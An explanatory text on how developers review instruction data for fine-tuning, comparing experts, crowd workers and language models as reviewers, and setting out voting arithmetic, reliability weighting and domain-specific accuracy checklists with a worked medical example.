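Some of the benefit developers expect from experts may come from knowing the task, regardless of profession. In *Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels*, Kohlenberg, Horns and colleagues (2024) had people read customer reviews and write down what each product could be used for. Seven of the researchers labelled 2,000 reviews after discussing the problem at length. Two commercial labelling companies and two OpenAI models labelled the same reviews. The researchers then trained a copy of the same small model, Flan-T5, on each set of labels.

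On a scale from 0 to 1, the model trained on the researchers' labels scored 0.60, and the models trained on the two companies' labels scored 0.30 and 0.18. GPT-4's labels produced a score of 0.62, which was statistically tied with the score from the researchers' labels. This was an early sign that language models would become a third kind of reviewer, alongside experts and crowd workers.

By the definitions used here, Kohlenberg and colleagues were trained annotators, although they call themselves experts. Studying a task for a few months doesn't make someone an authority on e-readers or flashlights. The companies' workers were also not a typical open crowd. So the experiment mainly compares people who understood the task very well with people who understood it less well, and the difference was large. The researchers had also labelled the test set, which favoured their own labels. But GPT-4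 matched them after seeing only six examples, so with better instructions the companies' workers could perhaps have come closer.

As with the medical abstracts, the cheaper labellers missed things. The researchers identified a use for the product in about 30% of the reviews, while the two companies identified one in only 24% and 18%.

However, the researchers were not very consistent. When six people labelled the same 100 reviews, their average agreement was 0.51 on the same 0-to-1 scale. Even experts can disagree when the question is vague, so a developer who sees them disagree should check whether the guidelines are unclear before blaming the experts.

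### How many crowd workers equal one expert

The classic estimate is that four crd workers' labels are needed to match one expert's. It comes from *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), for which Snow, O'Connor and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to repeat five labelling jobs that experts had already done. They collected ten independent labels for each item.

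In the main experiment, workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. A single worker agreed with the experts less than another expert did. The average of four workers' ratings agreed with the experts about as well as one expert's ratings did. Four is an average, though, and the number needed varied widely by emotion. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short of one expert.

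Snow and colleagues also trained a simple word-counting program on the headline ratings. With one crowd rating per headline, its predictions correlated at 0.137 with the experts' ratings, slightly better than the 0.122 it reached with one expert's ratings. With ten crowd ratings per headline, it reached 0.191. The researchers suspect that a single expert's bias affects all of their labels, whereas a crowd's biases partly cancel out. This is the best evidence that crowd labels can be as good for training as expert ones, but it isn't strong, because a program with a correlation of 0.12 barely works.

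The crowd even caught a mistake in the experts' labels. One task was to decide what "president" meant in each of 177 passages. The majority of workers disagreed with the official answer only once, in a sentence about the Egyptian president visiting Libya. The experts had marked "president" as the head of a company, while nine out of ten workers correctly chose a different meaning.

The prices and speeds from 2008 now look dated. All 21,690 labels cost $25.82, and ten workers finished a batch of 300 in under 11 minutes, though a harder task with 8,000 labels took 89 hours. The seven researchers who labelled product reviews each did about 100 an hour. A crowd is fast mainly because many people work at once, and a developer could get the same speed by hiring more experts, if enough existed.

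The figure of four does not apply to medicine or law. Snow and colleagues chose tasks that they expected non-experts to find natural, such as judging whether a headline is sad. Non-experts need more than instinct to judge whether two heart drugs are safe together, and asking a larger number of them may not help.

### The arithmetic of voting

A little probability shows when more votes help. Suppose that *n* reviewers, with *n* odd, each give a yes-or-no verdict on a pair. Each is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right with probability

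$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time and make errors independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. This is the chance that all three are right (34.3%) plus the chance that exactly two are (44.1%).

| Accuracy of each reviewer | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
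| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

It takes a majority vote of nine crowd workers who are each 70% accurate to match one expert who is 90% accurate, so the crowd is cheaper only if an expert verdict costs more than nine crowd verdicts. If the workers are less than 50% accurate, each extra pair of votes makes the majority verdict less accurate.

A reviewer can have high overall accuracy and still catch fewer than half of the bad pairs. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, 100 contain a subtle medical error. Each crowd worker correctly approves 95% of the good pairs but catches only 40% of the bad ones, similar to the low recall in the medical experiment. A single worker's overall accuracy is 89.5%. A majority vote of three workers raises accuracy to 92.9% but reduces the number of bad pairs caught from 40 to 35.

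With reviewers like these, the developer could do better than a majority vote by sending a pair to an expert whenever at least one of the three workers objects. That would catch 78 of the 100 bad pairs and wrongly flag about 128 good ones, so the expert would read and decide on around 207 pairs instead of 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, and a developer would need to measure the workers' recall on pairs with known errors before relying on this scheme.

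The calculation also assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, which is its weakest assumption. People learn the same false beliefs from the same sources. Many think antibiotics cure flu, for example. In an extreme case, every reviewer would be wrong about the same 30% of pairs and right about the rest. A majority vote would then be right 70% of the time, the same as a single reviewer, no matter how many people voted. Sending a pair to an expert after a single objection wouldn't help either, because nobody would object.

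### Confident wrong answers

A confident tone can mislead many reviewers at once. In 2023, some developers were training open models on ChatGPT's answers and reporting that their models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built several such imitations and had 71 Mechanical Turk workers compare their answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. Three workers rated each prompt without knowing which answer was ChatGPT's. They judged about 70% of the best imitation's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

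On factual questions about Wikipedia topics, however, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, scored 20% before it was trained to imitate ChatGPT and 15% afterwards. ChatGPT scored 31%. The model had learned ChatGPT's style instead. GPT-4 classed the tone of 57% of its answers as authoritative before the training and 98% afterwards. In one example, an imitation model compared two machine-learning methods in a tidy list in which every point was false.

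Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowd workers who lack subject knowledge or have little time are easily misled by style. That is probably right, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. The workers chose the answer they preferred overall, and nobody asked them to look for errors. The factual test used different questions from the 255 prompts. No experts rated the same answers, so the study can't show how many mistakes a specialist would have caught. The researchers had also removed all the programming prompts because they thought crowd workers could not review them reliably. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd's, so replacing the workers with a language model would not have solved the problem.

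Later research has supported imitation more than it has supported the critics of imitation. The 12-point gain that Li and colleagues got from 4,618 reasoning traces is hard to explain as a change of style, though *Teaching LLMs How to Learn with Contextual Fine-Tuning* (2025) still cites the 2023 result as showing that instruction tuning teaches a format without adding ability. The 2025 paper also describes critique fine-tuning, a newer alternative in which the model learns to criticise flawed responses instead of copying good ones. This method did better than ordinary SFT on mathematics tests. Narrow imitation worked even in 2023, when Gudibande and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to the same type of question as the test and raised its score from 20% to 27%.

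They also suspected that training a model on facts it did not know would teach it to guess, and experiments by Gekhman and colleagues later supported this. The warning about raters probably matters more now, because today's models make far more convincing mistakes than a 13-billion-parameter imitation model did.

### Giving better reviewers more weight

A simple majority treats a careful reviewer and a careless one alike. If a developer knows how accurate each reviewer is, it can weight their votes. For yes-or-no verdicts with independent mistakes, the best weight for a reviewer with accuracy *a* is

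$$w = \log \frac{a}{1-a}$$

as long as the reviewer is equally accurate on good and bad pairs, and good and bad pairs are equally common. An accuracy of 90% gives a weight of 2.2, and 60% gives 0.4, so one excellent reviewer outvotes five mediocre ones. At 50% the weight is zero. Below that it is negative, and the verdict counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

Snow and colleagues estimated each worker's accuracy from a small set of items with expert answers, then weighted the workers' votes accordingly. They let a worker's error rate vary with the true answer, which matters for reviewers who approve almost everything. Compared with a simple majority vote, weighting improved accuracy by about 4 percentage points when workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, and by 3.4 points when they put events in order. This uses experts efficiently, because a few hundred expert verdicts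 can improve thousands of crowd verdicts.

Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate reviewers' error rates without any expert answers. Their method starts from a guess at the true answers, typically the majority vote. It uses the guess to estimate how often each reviewer gives each verdict when the true answer is "good" and when it is "bad". It then uses those rates to weight the votes and re-estimate the probable true answers. The two steps repeat until the estimates barely change.

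This works only if several people label each item and the majority is mostly right. When unreliable reviewers outnumber reliable ones and tend to agree, the procedure can settle on wrong answers and mark down the reviewers who were right. A specialist who recognises an error everyone else missed could easily look like the least reliable reviewer.

In April 2026, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, moved the estimate of reliability into the training of the model itself. Suppose a question *x* has *K* possible answers, and annotator *i* has given the answer *y*. REALM treats that answer as a mixture of what the model would say and a random guess:

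$$P(y \mid x, i) = \beta_i\, P_\theta(y \mid x) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

The number *β<sub>i</sub>*, between 0 and 1, is the annotator's reliability. Training adjusts it together with the model's weights *θ* to make the observed answers as probable as possible. If every annotator has a reliability of 1, this is ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers.

Suppose an annotator answers a four-option question by choosing an option to which the model assigns a probability of 0.05. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, the mixture gives that answer a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.07. Most of this comes from the model's term, so training still moves the model towards the answer about 64% as strongly as normal. If the reliability is 0.1, the probability is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.23. Nearly all of this comes from the guessing term, so the answer has only about 2% of its normal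 effect on the model.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on three datasets with real crowd labels, covering personal attacks, toxic comments and film reviews. It beat the best available alternative in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 percentage points on average. The gain over ordinary training was about 4.2 points when each item had only one label, which made voting impossible. The gain over the best alternative was about 1.6 points when each item kept all its labels and the alternatives also included majority voting and Dawid–Skene.

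Even these figures are probably higher than most developers should expect. The researchers built each test from the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct answers, leaving out the middle. A typical crowd has fewer annotators at these extremes, so there is less to gain. On a fourth dataset, whose raters were all trained and about equally good, REALM made no difference.

The weakness of the older methods was clearer in simulations. With one annotator who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time, Dawid–Skene did worse than ordinary training on all five datasets. On a set of biomedical questions, the model trained on Dawid–Skene's answers scored 18.6%, compared with 60.8% with REALM. Two annotators this inaccurate are an extreme case, but a crowd might be nearly as inaccurate on questions that play on a popular misconception.

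REALM presumably does better here because a pretrained model provides evidence about the answers besides the votes. If so, it should do worst when an expert corrects a mistake that the model and the crowd both make, because the expert then looks like a guesser. Developers hire experts to find this kind of mistake, but Ghiasvand and colleagues did not test this case.

The method also can't be applied directly to most instruction data, because it needs a fixed list of possible answers and a free-form response has none. A developer could in principle train a small model with REALM to predict reviewers' verdicts on pairs, then use those predictions to filter the data. But the reliability estimates were poor for questions with only two answers, where one annotator with a true reliability of 0.9 received an estimate of 0.28. A choice of "accept", "correct" or "reject" should therefore work better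 than a yes or no. The largest model tested had 780 million parameters. Each annotator had a single reliability score across all question types, so a cardiologist would count as equally reliable on heart disease and kidney disease.

### Reviewers who use chatbots

If three reviewers get their ratings by pasting the same instruction-response pair into the same chatbot, the ratings are effectively one judgement. The developer has paid for human review but received an LLM's judgement, possibly from the same model that wrote the response.

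The first measurements of language model use by crowd workers came from Mechanical Turk. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers used a language model when asked to summarise texts. A follow-up later that year, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), estimated the rate at around 30% when workers had no instructions about using language models. Asking workers not to use them and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. The summaries written with language models were good but resembled one another.

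Newer figures are less precise. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had noticed workers using language models. This is a poor measure of how many workers use them, because it counts researchers who noticed any use at all. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, which suggests that some of the others had missed it. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted to using language models for open-ended questions.

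Detecting AI use is mostly guesswork. The signs researchers mentioned most often were writing that sounded like AI and suspiciously fast work. Only five of the 44 had used detection software, and no such tool is reliable. Detection is even harder for a developer who collects only "accept" or "reject", because a one-word verdict has no style to examine, only timing. Asking reviewers to explain each verdict provides more evidence, but it may also tempt them to have a chatbot write the explanations.

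All of these rates are for writing tasks. Crowd workers may be less tempted to use a chatbot when they only have to judge tone quickly, and more tempted when they face a medical question they can't answer themselves. If so, they would rely on chatbots most where their own judgement is weakest.

Higher pay and better qualifications don't remove the temptation to use AI. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported in September that several contractors who help improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Their rules ban ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and AI detectors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). These are individual cases, and nobody seems to have measured how often paid experts do this. The closest figure comes incidentally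 from the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, in which nine of the 155 researchers (6%) admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of it. Nobody had told them not to, and people who break a rule are less likely to admit it, so this figure is a poor guide to what contractors do.

An expert who uses a chatbot still has an advantage over a crowd worker who does, because the expert can recognise a bad answer, but this helps only if the expert reads the answer.

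### Where range matters more than knowledge

Some checks are better done by many different people. One physician can confirm a dose but is a poor judge of whether a frightened patient would find an explanation clear, or whether a joke would offend someone from another background. Snow and colleagues found a small benefit from adding crowd workers even when experts were available. They measured each expert against an average rating, and agreement rose from 0.58 to 0.61 when they included the crowd's ratings in that average.

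Chatbots especially threaten the range of perspectives that crowd workers offer, because a hundred workers who all consult the same model provide little more range than one. When 127 researchers described in their own words how machine-written answers affect crowd research, 24 mentioned that the answers are more alike, and 16 that they reflect fewer human perspectives.

### Checks that a crowd can do well

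Crowd workers do best when everything they need is on the screen or is common knowledge. In instruction data, responses based on a text supplied in the request, such as summaries, are a good example. When Snow and colleagues asked workers whether one sentence follows from another, the majority answer of ten workers was right 89.7% of the time, while experts in earlier studies had agreed with each other 91% to 96% of the time. A crowd could probably also check whether a summary adds claims that the original text doesn't contain, if the text is not too technical.

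Crowd workers can do some technical tasks. In *Automatically Extracting Subroutine Summary Descriptions from Unstructured Comments* (2019), workers who did not need to know any programming picked out the part of a code comment that summarised what the code does. They could mostly do this by discarding text that was obviously about something else, but they could not have judged whether the summary was correct. Five workers read each comment at five cents apiece, far less than professionals would have cost.

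Crowd workers are also well suited to finding irrelevant and duplicate items. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (2023), three laypeople repeated checks that medical experts had made on collections of skin images. They were about as good as the experts at spotting images that did not belong, except in one collection where the experts agreed poorly with one another. They may also have been good enough at spotting near-duplicates, but there were too few near-duplicates to be sure. With instruction data, crowd workers could similarly look for responses that are cut off or ignore the question, and for pairs that repeat another pair in slightly different words.

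Crowd workers can also notice some statements that need checking, even if they can't check them. *WikiSQE* (2023) tested non-experts on 11 kinds of problem that Wikipedia's editors mark in articles. They were fairly accurate at recognising sentences that needed a citation, needed an update or had disputed neutrality, but did badly on several other kinds. Crowd workers could therefore mark the claims in a medical response that need a source, and a physician could judge only those.

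But a fine-tuned model beat the non-experts on 10 of the 11 kinds of problem. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) found that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than a crowd at ordinary labelling of tweets and news articles, at roughly a thirtieth of the price, and models have improved a great deal since. Software can therefore do much of the routine work that a crowd could take over from experts. The case for using crowd workers is strongest for questions about people's own reactions, such as whether they understood an explanation or found it condescending. A layperson's answer to those questions is the evidence the developer needs, provided the layperson, and not a model, wrote it.

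## Writing the checklist for quality and accuracy

If a developer asks reviewers only whether an instruction pair is "good", each has to decide what that means, and even careful reviewers will decide differently. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), annotators had to find the "key financials" in company reports. They worked full-time for several weeks, without time pressure, and had instructions to double-check every answer. Those who skipped the company's one-page summary and went straight to the balance sheet still tended to miss the figures that the company considered most important, because "key" had no agreed definition. Telling them to use the summary page would probably have helped more than more care.

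*BigFinanceBench* (2026), a test for AI financial analysts, allows a grading criterion only if at least 95 of 100 finance experts would agree that it belongs in a perfect answer. The rule doesn't require an actual poll, so a physician can use it to word checklist items by imagining whether other physicians would agree. "Is the advice appropriate?" would fail this test, but "Does the dose match the current guideline for a patient of this age?" might pass.

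The main published guide for health care is the tutorial by Nazar and colleagues, who adapted criteria that other researchers had used to judge finished models' answers. They propose four dimensions. Scientific and clinical quality covers whether a pair is correct, complete, current and useful in practice. Logic and reasoning covers whether the response follows from the request and is internally consistent. Expression covers clarity and empathy, and safety covers bias, harmful advice, misinformation and whether the response states its limits. Reviewers usually score such dimensions from 1 to 5, or answer "yes", "unclear" or "no".

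This is a good list of topics, but a reviewer could not work from it directly. A score of 3 for scientific and clinical quality might mean that the answer is outdated, incomplete or about a situation that never arises in a clinic. The tutorial requires removing harmful samples but otherwise has no rule for turning scores into a verdict. A working checklist needs narrower questions and a rule for combining the answers.

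### Checking the request

Experts who audit questions and answers together often find more faults in the questions. *FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) rechecked 1,330 questions from four public finance datasets, corrected 95 answers and clarified 113 ambiguous questions. For *EngIntervene* (2026), seven engineers checked 500 questions from a new engineering test and found 19 ambiguous or unanswerable questions and 10 with wrong reference answers. Both studies concerned test questions, but developers write training pairs in much the same way.

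The reviewer should first check that the request is clear. Tang and colleagues give an example question about a hedge fund that starts the year with $120 million and earns 35%. The fund charges 2% of its year-end assets, plus an incentive fee of 20% of profit with a 5% "hurdle", the return it must reach before the incentive fee begins. The published answer, that investors keep $32.21 million of the profit, applies the 20% only to profit above the hurdle. Some funds that clear the hurdle charge the fee on the whole profit, which would leave investors with $31.01 million. The question omits which method this fund uses, and a layperson would probably not notice.

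The request also has to be answerable. Nazar and colleagues illustrate fabrication by pairing the question "What is the success rate of a new drug for heart failure?" with an invented figure of 95%. The request names no drug, so the only right response would be to ask which one. Another of their samples is a question about "the latest study on hypertension", whose right answer changes with every new study. *BigFinanceBench* bans phrases such as "the latest quarter" for this reason.

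A second expert can test whether a question is answerable by attempting it. In *PolyReal* (2026), a benchmark in polymer science, a second specialist attempted every problem blind and flagged ambiguities and missing points. This is slow, and developers of large datasets now leave it to models. For *Jais 3* (2026), an Arabic model, other language models wrote about 98,000 questions in law, finance and medicine from quoted passages, and the developers kept a question only if an independent attempt reached the expected answer. The filter costs little to run and removes many broken questions. It presumably also removes sound questions that were too hard for the model, which may be the most valuable ones.

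The last two checks are whether a request is realistic and whether it is complete. A realistic request is one that somebody would send, and a nurse or a patient may judge this better than a professor. A complete request includes everything the response depends on. Anyone can see that a request for a summary is missing its document, and software can often detect a table that has lost its headers or units, a defect for which *FinanceComplexQA* (2026) discards material. But it takes a clinician to notice that a question about a drug dose leaves out the patient's kidney function.

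### Kinds of inaccuracy

"Is the response accurate?" is too broad a question, because reviewers have to look for different errors in different ways. The table lists eight kinds of error. Its last column is a judgement, because Nazar and colleagues observe that health professionals spot false content more easily than patients do but don't break this down by type of error.

| Error | Example | Could a careful layperson catch it? |
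|---|---|---|
| False statement | The normal ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, is 10% to 20%. (It is roughly 50% to 70%.) | Only by looking it up |
| Faulty reasoning | A stress test showed a moderate risk of coronary artery disease, so the patient has the disease. | Often, if all the facts are on the screen |
| Wrong calculation | The hedge fund's 2% fee applies to its opening assets instead of its year-end assets, which gives $32.88 million. | The arithmetic, yes. The choice of formula, rarely. |
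| Outdated guidance | Advice for a retired person cites insurance rules that have since changed. | Rarely |
| Wrong jurisdiction or population | A child receives the adult dose. | Only if the mismatch is obvious |
| Invented citation | A "global trial" that never took place proves that a drug works. | Often, with a search |
| Dangerous omission | Advice to take paracetamol for flu doesn't mention that many flu remedies already contain it. | Rarely, because nothing on the page is wrong |
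| Unjustified certainty | Chest pain after a meal "is just indigestion". | Often |

The stress-test example comes from one of the tutorial's own model answers. The task is to extract a patient's diagnoses from a record that includes "past MI" (myocardial infarction, a heart attack) and "moderate CAD risk". The answer lists "MI" and "CAD (moderate risk)", which turns a risk into a diagnosis and drops the word "past". Anyone comparing the two lines could see that the word is missing, but a cardiologist would also know why it matters. The same record mentions chest pain and raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, so a reader could easily mistake an old heart attack for a current one.

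Invented citations get the most publicity but are among the easier errors to find. In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) describe a harder case. A user has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. The response is yes, with a citation to Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule exists, concerns appeal deadlines and sets a 30-day limit, so a layperson who looked it up would be reassured. But the user has 60 days, because the next paragraph, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), sets a longer deadline when a federal agency is a party.

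Reviewers of legal data therefore need to ask several questions about each source. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose five: does it exist, does it support the claim, does it apply to this court and these facts, was it in force on the relevant date, and does it have the authority the response gives it? Reviewers can use the last question to catch a response that presents a dissenting opinion as binding law. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) adds that attorneys weigh how closely the facts of a cited case resemble their own.

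Even in published datasets, answers can be wrong because they rely on outdated rules or overlook local ones. In *From Query to Counsel*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to flag suspect answers in LawBench, a widely used Chinese legal test, and legal professionals then reviewed them line by line. They corrected 340 of 500 answers. One original answer, about a parent who had driven drunk in 2011, overlooked that drunk driving became a crime in China only on May 1 of that year. Another cited outdated insurance provisions and ignored regional retirement rules.

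The 68% error rate depends on the checklist. In several of the eight corrections that Lu and colleagues print, reviewers faulted the answer for not citing the governing law, so reviewers without that requirement might have passed more of the 500. Four of the eight corrections are for answers that missed what the user had asked, which a layperson could have noticed.

Some developers use a program to update old answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)*, trained a Chinese legal model on public question-and-answer data. After China's new Civil Code took effect, they used a dictionary to replace old legal terms with new ones. This works when only a term has changed, but if the rule has changed too, the replacement makes an outdated answer sound current. A lawyer should therefore read at least a sample of the altered pairs.

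### Checking quality separately

A response can be true and still be a poor training example. It may miss the point, leave out part of what the user wanted, or use the wrong tone or format. The tutorial's sample response to a smoker who has had a heart attack gives sound advice, but it opens with the fragment "Quitting smoking." punctuated as a sentence. An editor could fix the grammar in seconds.

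Much of quality depends on what the developer wants. *Soro* (2026), a Tajik model for schools, was meant to sound like a teacher, so its 40,000 synthetic pairs use metaphors and follow-up questions that would be out of place in a contract summary. Native speakers who audited a sample judged tone separately from factual correctness. *WangchanThaiInstruct* (Limkonchotiwat, Tuchinda and colleagues, 2025) is a Thai dataset of 35,014 pairs on law, medicine, finance and retail. Its expert reviewers required every response to give an answer and then elaborate on it, so the one-word response "Beta-blocker" would have failed, though it is acceptable in the medical tutorial.

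Limkonchotiwat and colleagues put factual accuracy and completeness in a single criterion. A response that says how long to avoid heavy meals before exercise but doesn't explain why fails this criterion, just as a false response does. The developer can't tell from the number of failures how many responses were false. It seems better to treat a missing explanation as a quality fault and a missing warning as an accuracy error, because only the missing warning is likely to hurt anyone.

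Other projects choose different criteria. The Huawei linguists used nine dimensions, while the doctors who reviewed DoctorFLAN, a Chinese medical dataset, judged correctness and practicality.

### Severity levels and score caps

An average score can hide a serious error. If a reviewer gives a response five out of five for relevance, readability, tone and format, but one out of five for accuracy, the average is 4.2, and a developer who keeps everything above 4 will train on a well-written but false response. This also happens in practice. On *EngIntervene*'s questions about changes to an engineering design, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 earned about 68% of the available points, but only 31% of its answers met every required condition without a critical error.

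A single overall grade has the same weakness, because a score of 4 out of 5 could mean either a clumsy sentence or a missing safety factor. In *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) wrote a detailed rubric for 57,750 synthetic engineering pairs. But before release, they had GPT-5.1 rate a random 10% of the pairs, giving each one score out of five and a short note. No engineers took part in that check.

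Taranukhin and Shwartz solve the problem with vetoes. A response that states an unsupported deadline or eligibility rule as settled law in a high-risk case gets zero for how it handled the request, however helpful the rest is. Less dangerous failures limit the credit a response can earn. For instruction data, a developer could write

$$S = \min(\bar{q},\, c)$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the average of the reviewer's scores and *c* is a cap set by the worst error. A critical error, which could cause serious injury or loss if a user acted on it, might cap the score at 1. A major error, which would mislead the user about something that matters, might cap it at 2. A minor error, such as a slightly wrong date in a historical aside, would leave the score alone. With a critical error, the response that averaged 4.2 would score 1. These caps are only a suggestion, and nobody has tested whether they lead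 to better models than other caps would.

Reviewers also need to know which statements are most important to check. Taranukhin and Shwartz would check the "consequential" claims, meaning those that could change a user's legal action, deadline, rights or decision to get professional help. The idea also applies to medicine. A response about metoprolol may contain a dozen statements, and a reviewer short of time should look up the three or four a patient might act on.

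Strict caps could push reviewers towards approving only overly cautious answers. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore also count a response as a failure if it withholds information that the law clearly supports. If reviewers always approve "please consult a lawyer", the model will learn to give few other answers.

### Checklists in law, engineering and finance

Published checklists reflect what goes wrong in each field. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test on US company filings, has a short list of numerical errors that a general reviewer could easily miss, such as a correct figure from the wrong quarter.

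| Field | What reviewers check | A typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine (Nazar and colleagues) | Correctness, currency, clinical usefulness, clarity, empathy, harm | Telling a patient who feels fine to stop taking medication |
| Law (Taranukhin and Shwartz) | Whether each source exists, supports the claim, applies, is current and has the stated authority, and whether the response should have asked for more facts | A real rule that doesn't apply to the user |
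| Engineering (Naser and colleagues) | Accuracy, units, choice of method, stated assumptions, a sanity check, clarity, realism, traceable steps | A right formula outside the range where it holds |
| Finance (*Fin-RATE*) | Rounding, units and scale, time period, formula | Thousands reported as millions |

The legal checklist covers sources in much more detail than the medical one, and the engineering checklist covers the working in more detail. *EngIntervene* also requires a design change to solve the problem while keeping every condition that held before, so a stronger bracket that blocks the maintenance hatch fails. Reviewers of medical data could apply the same test to a treatment that helps one condition and worsens another.

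The law and finance lists are for grading models' answers, so we can only infer their value for training data. Taranukhin and Shwartz tried their scheme on only 18 answers, all of which they wrote themselves. Their trial shows that the labels are usable, but not how often each fault occurs.

A checklist needs a "not applicable" option because not every question fits every pair. Without one, reviewers will tick "pass" for checks they never made. Naser and colleagues vary their rubric by task and level. Units matter in a calculation but not in a definition, and a sanity check is required in professional calculations but only encouraged at undergraduate level. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, worked with licensed lawyers on a list of 27 error types for AI legal agents. An error in applying the law to the facts was possible in over 89% of their test items, while choosing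 the wrong court was possible in far fewer.

Zhou and colleagues also found that legal agents sometimes reached the right answer for the wrong reason, so the checklist should have separate items for the conclusion and the reasoning. Reviewers should finish the checklist even after they find a fault, because there may be others. In the *EngIntervene* audit, 26 of the 500 questions failed, with a total of 62 failed checks.

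### A medical answer from request to verdict

This invented pair resembles one of the tutorial's samples. A patient who takes metoprolol for high blood pressure feels fine and asks whether it is safe to stop. The response reads: "High blood pressure rarely causes symptoms, so feeling fine doesn't mean it has gone. Please don't stop without talking to your doctor. If you both agree that you no longer need metoprolol, you can take your last tablet on the agreed day. The drug leaves the body within about two days, so there is no need to reduce the dose gradually."

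A patient who stops metoprolol suddenly may develop chest pain or even a heart attack, especially if they have coronary artery disease. During treatment the heart becomes more sensitive to adrenaline, and it stays that way for a while after the drug is gone. Doctors therefore usually lower the dose over one to two weeks. Most lay readers would still approve the answer, because it is friendly and clear and refers the patient to a doctor.

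| Check | Result | What the reviewer records |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Pass | Clear and realistic. The patient's heart history is missing, so the response should be safe for someone with coronary disease. |
| Relevance, readability, tone, format | Pass | Five out of five |
| False statement | Fail | "There is no need to reduce the dose gradually." The prescribing information for metoprolol advises reducing it over one to two weeks. Record the section, edition and date. |
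| Faulty reasoning | Fail | The drug does leave the body quickly, but it does not follow that stopping suddenly is safe. |
| Calculation, citation | Not applicable | The response contains neither. |
| Outdated guidance | Pass | The reviewer checked the current edition, and the error isn't a matter of date. |
| Jurisdiction or population | Fail | The advice is most dangerous for people with coronary disease, and the response doesn't exclude them. |
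| Dangerous omission | Fail | No warning about chest pain after stopping |
| Unjustified certainty | Fail | Firm advice without knowing the patient's heart history |

The error is critical, so the score is capped at 1 and the reviewer must either correct the pair or reject it. Correction makes sense here because patients do ask this question and only the last two sentences are wrong. The reviewer could replace them with: "If you both agree that you no longer need metoprolol, your doctor will usually lower the dose over one to two weeks, because stopping suddenly can bring on chest pain or a heart attack. If you get chest pain, call for emergency help."

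The reviewer would be right to reject the pair if the whole response depended on the error, or if the request couldn't be fixed. If the only fault had been a missing comma, the reviewer could have accepted the pair.

The record should let another clinician check the decision without repeating the search. In the Thai project, experts who rejected a sample had to give references and reasons. *BigFinanceBench* keeps the reviewer's name and a log with each item. Nazar and colleagues recommend storing the source of every pair in the dataset. When the guidance on metoprolol changes, the developer can then find the pairs that depend on it.

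### Checks on the whole dataset

Reviewers who look at one pair at a time can't see what the dataset lacks. Naser and colleagues controlled coverage with a grid of 55 engineering subjects, seven kinds of task and three levels of difficulty, with 50 pairs in each of the 1,155 cells. Wu and colleagues used a program to group similar pairs, then sampled from every group. Software can do this counting, but an expert has to decide what the grid should contain. Equal numbers are rarely ideal. For example, a model for family doctors needs more pairs on chest pain than on tropical parasites.

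Programs find exact duplicates easily. Near-duplicates are harder, because two examples with similar wording can differ in an important way. For instance, two questions about appeal deadlines might be identical except that the opponent is a federal agency in one, where the right answer is 60 days, and a private company in the other, where it is 30. A similarity filter could delete one of them, even though the pair would teach the model that the deadline depends on the opponent. An expert should therefore check a sample of what the filter removes.

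Overlap between training data and test questions makes a model look better than it is, but checking for it seldom requires an expert. Limkonchotiwat and colleagues divided their data by source document, so that no article supplied both training and test pairs. Developers who use outside tests also have to search their training data for the test questions, including reworded copies.

Software can remove names and addresses from medical records, but a patient may still be recognizable from a rare disease, an age and a small town. A clinician is more likely to realize how rare that combination is. Nazar and colleagues warn that someone may also be able to infer personal details from synthetic records if the original dataset was small.

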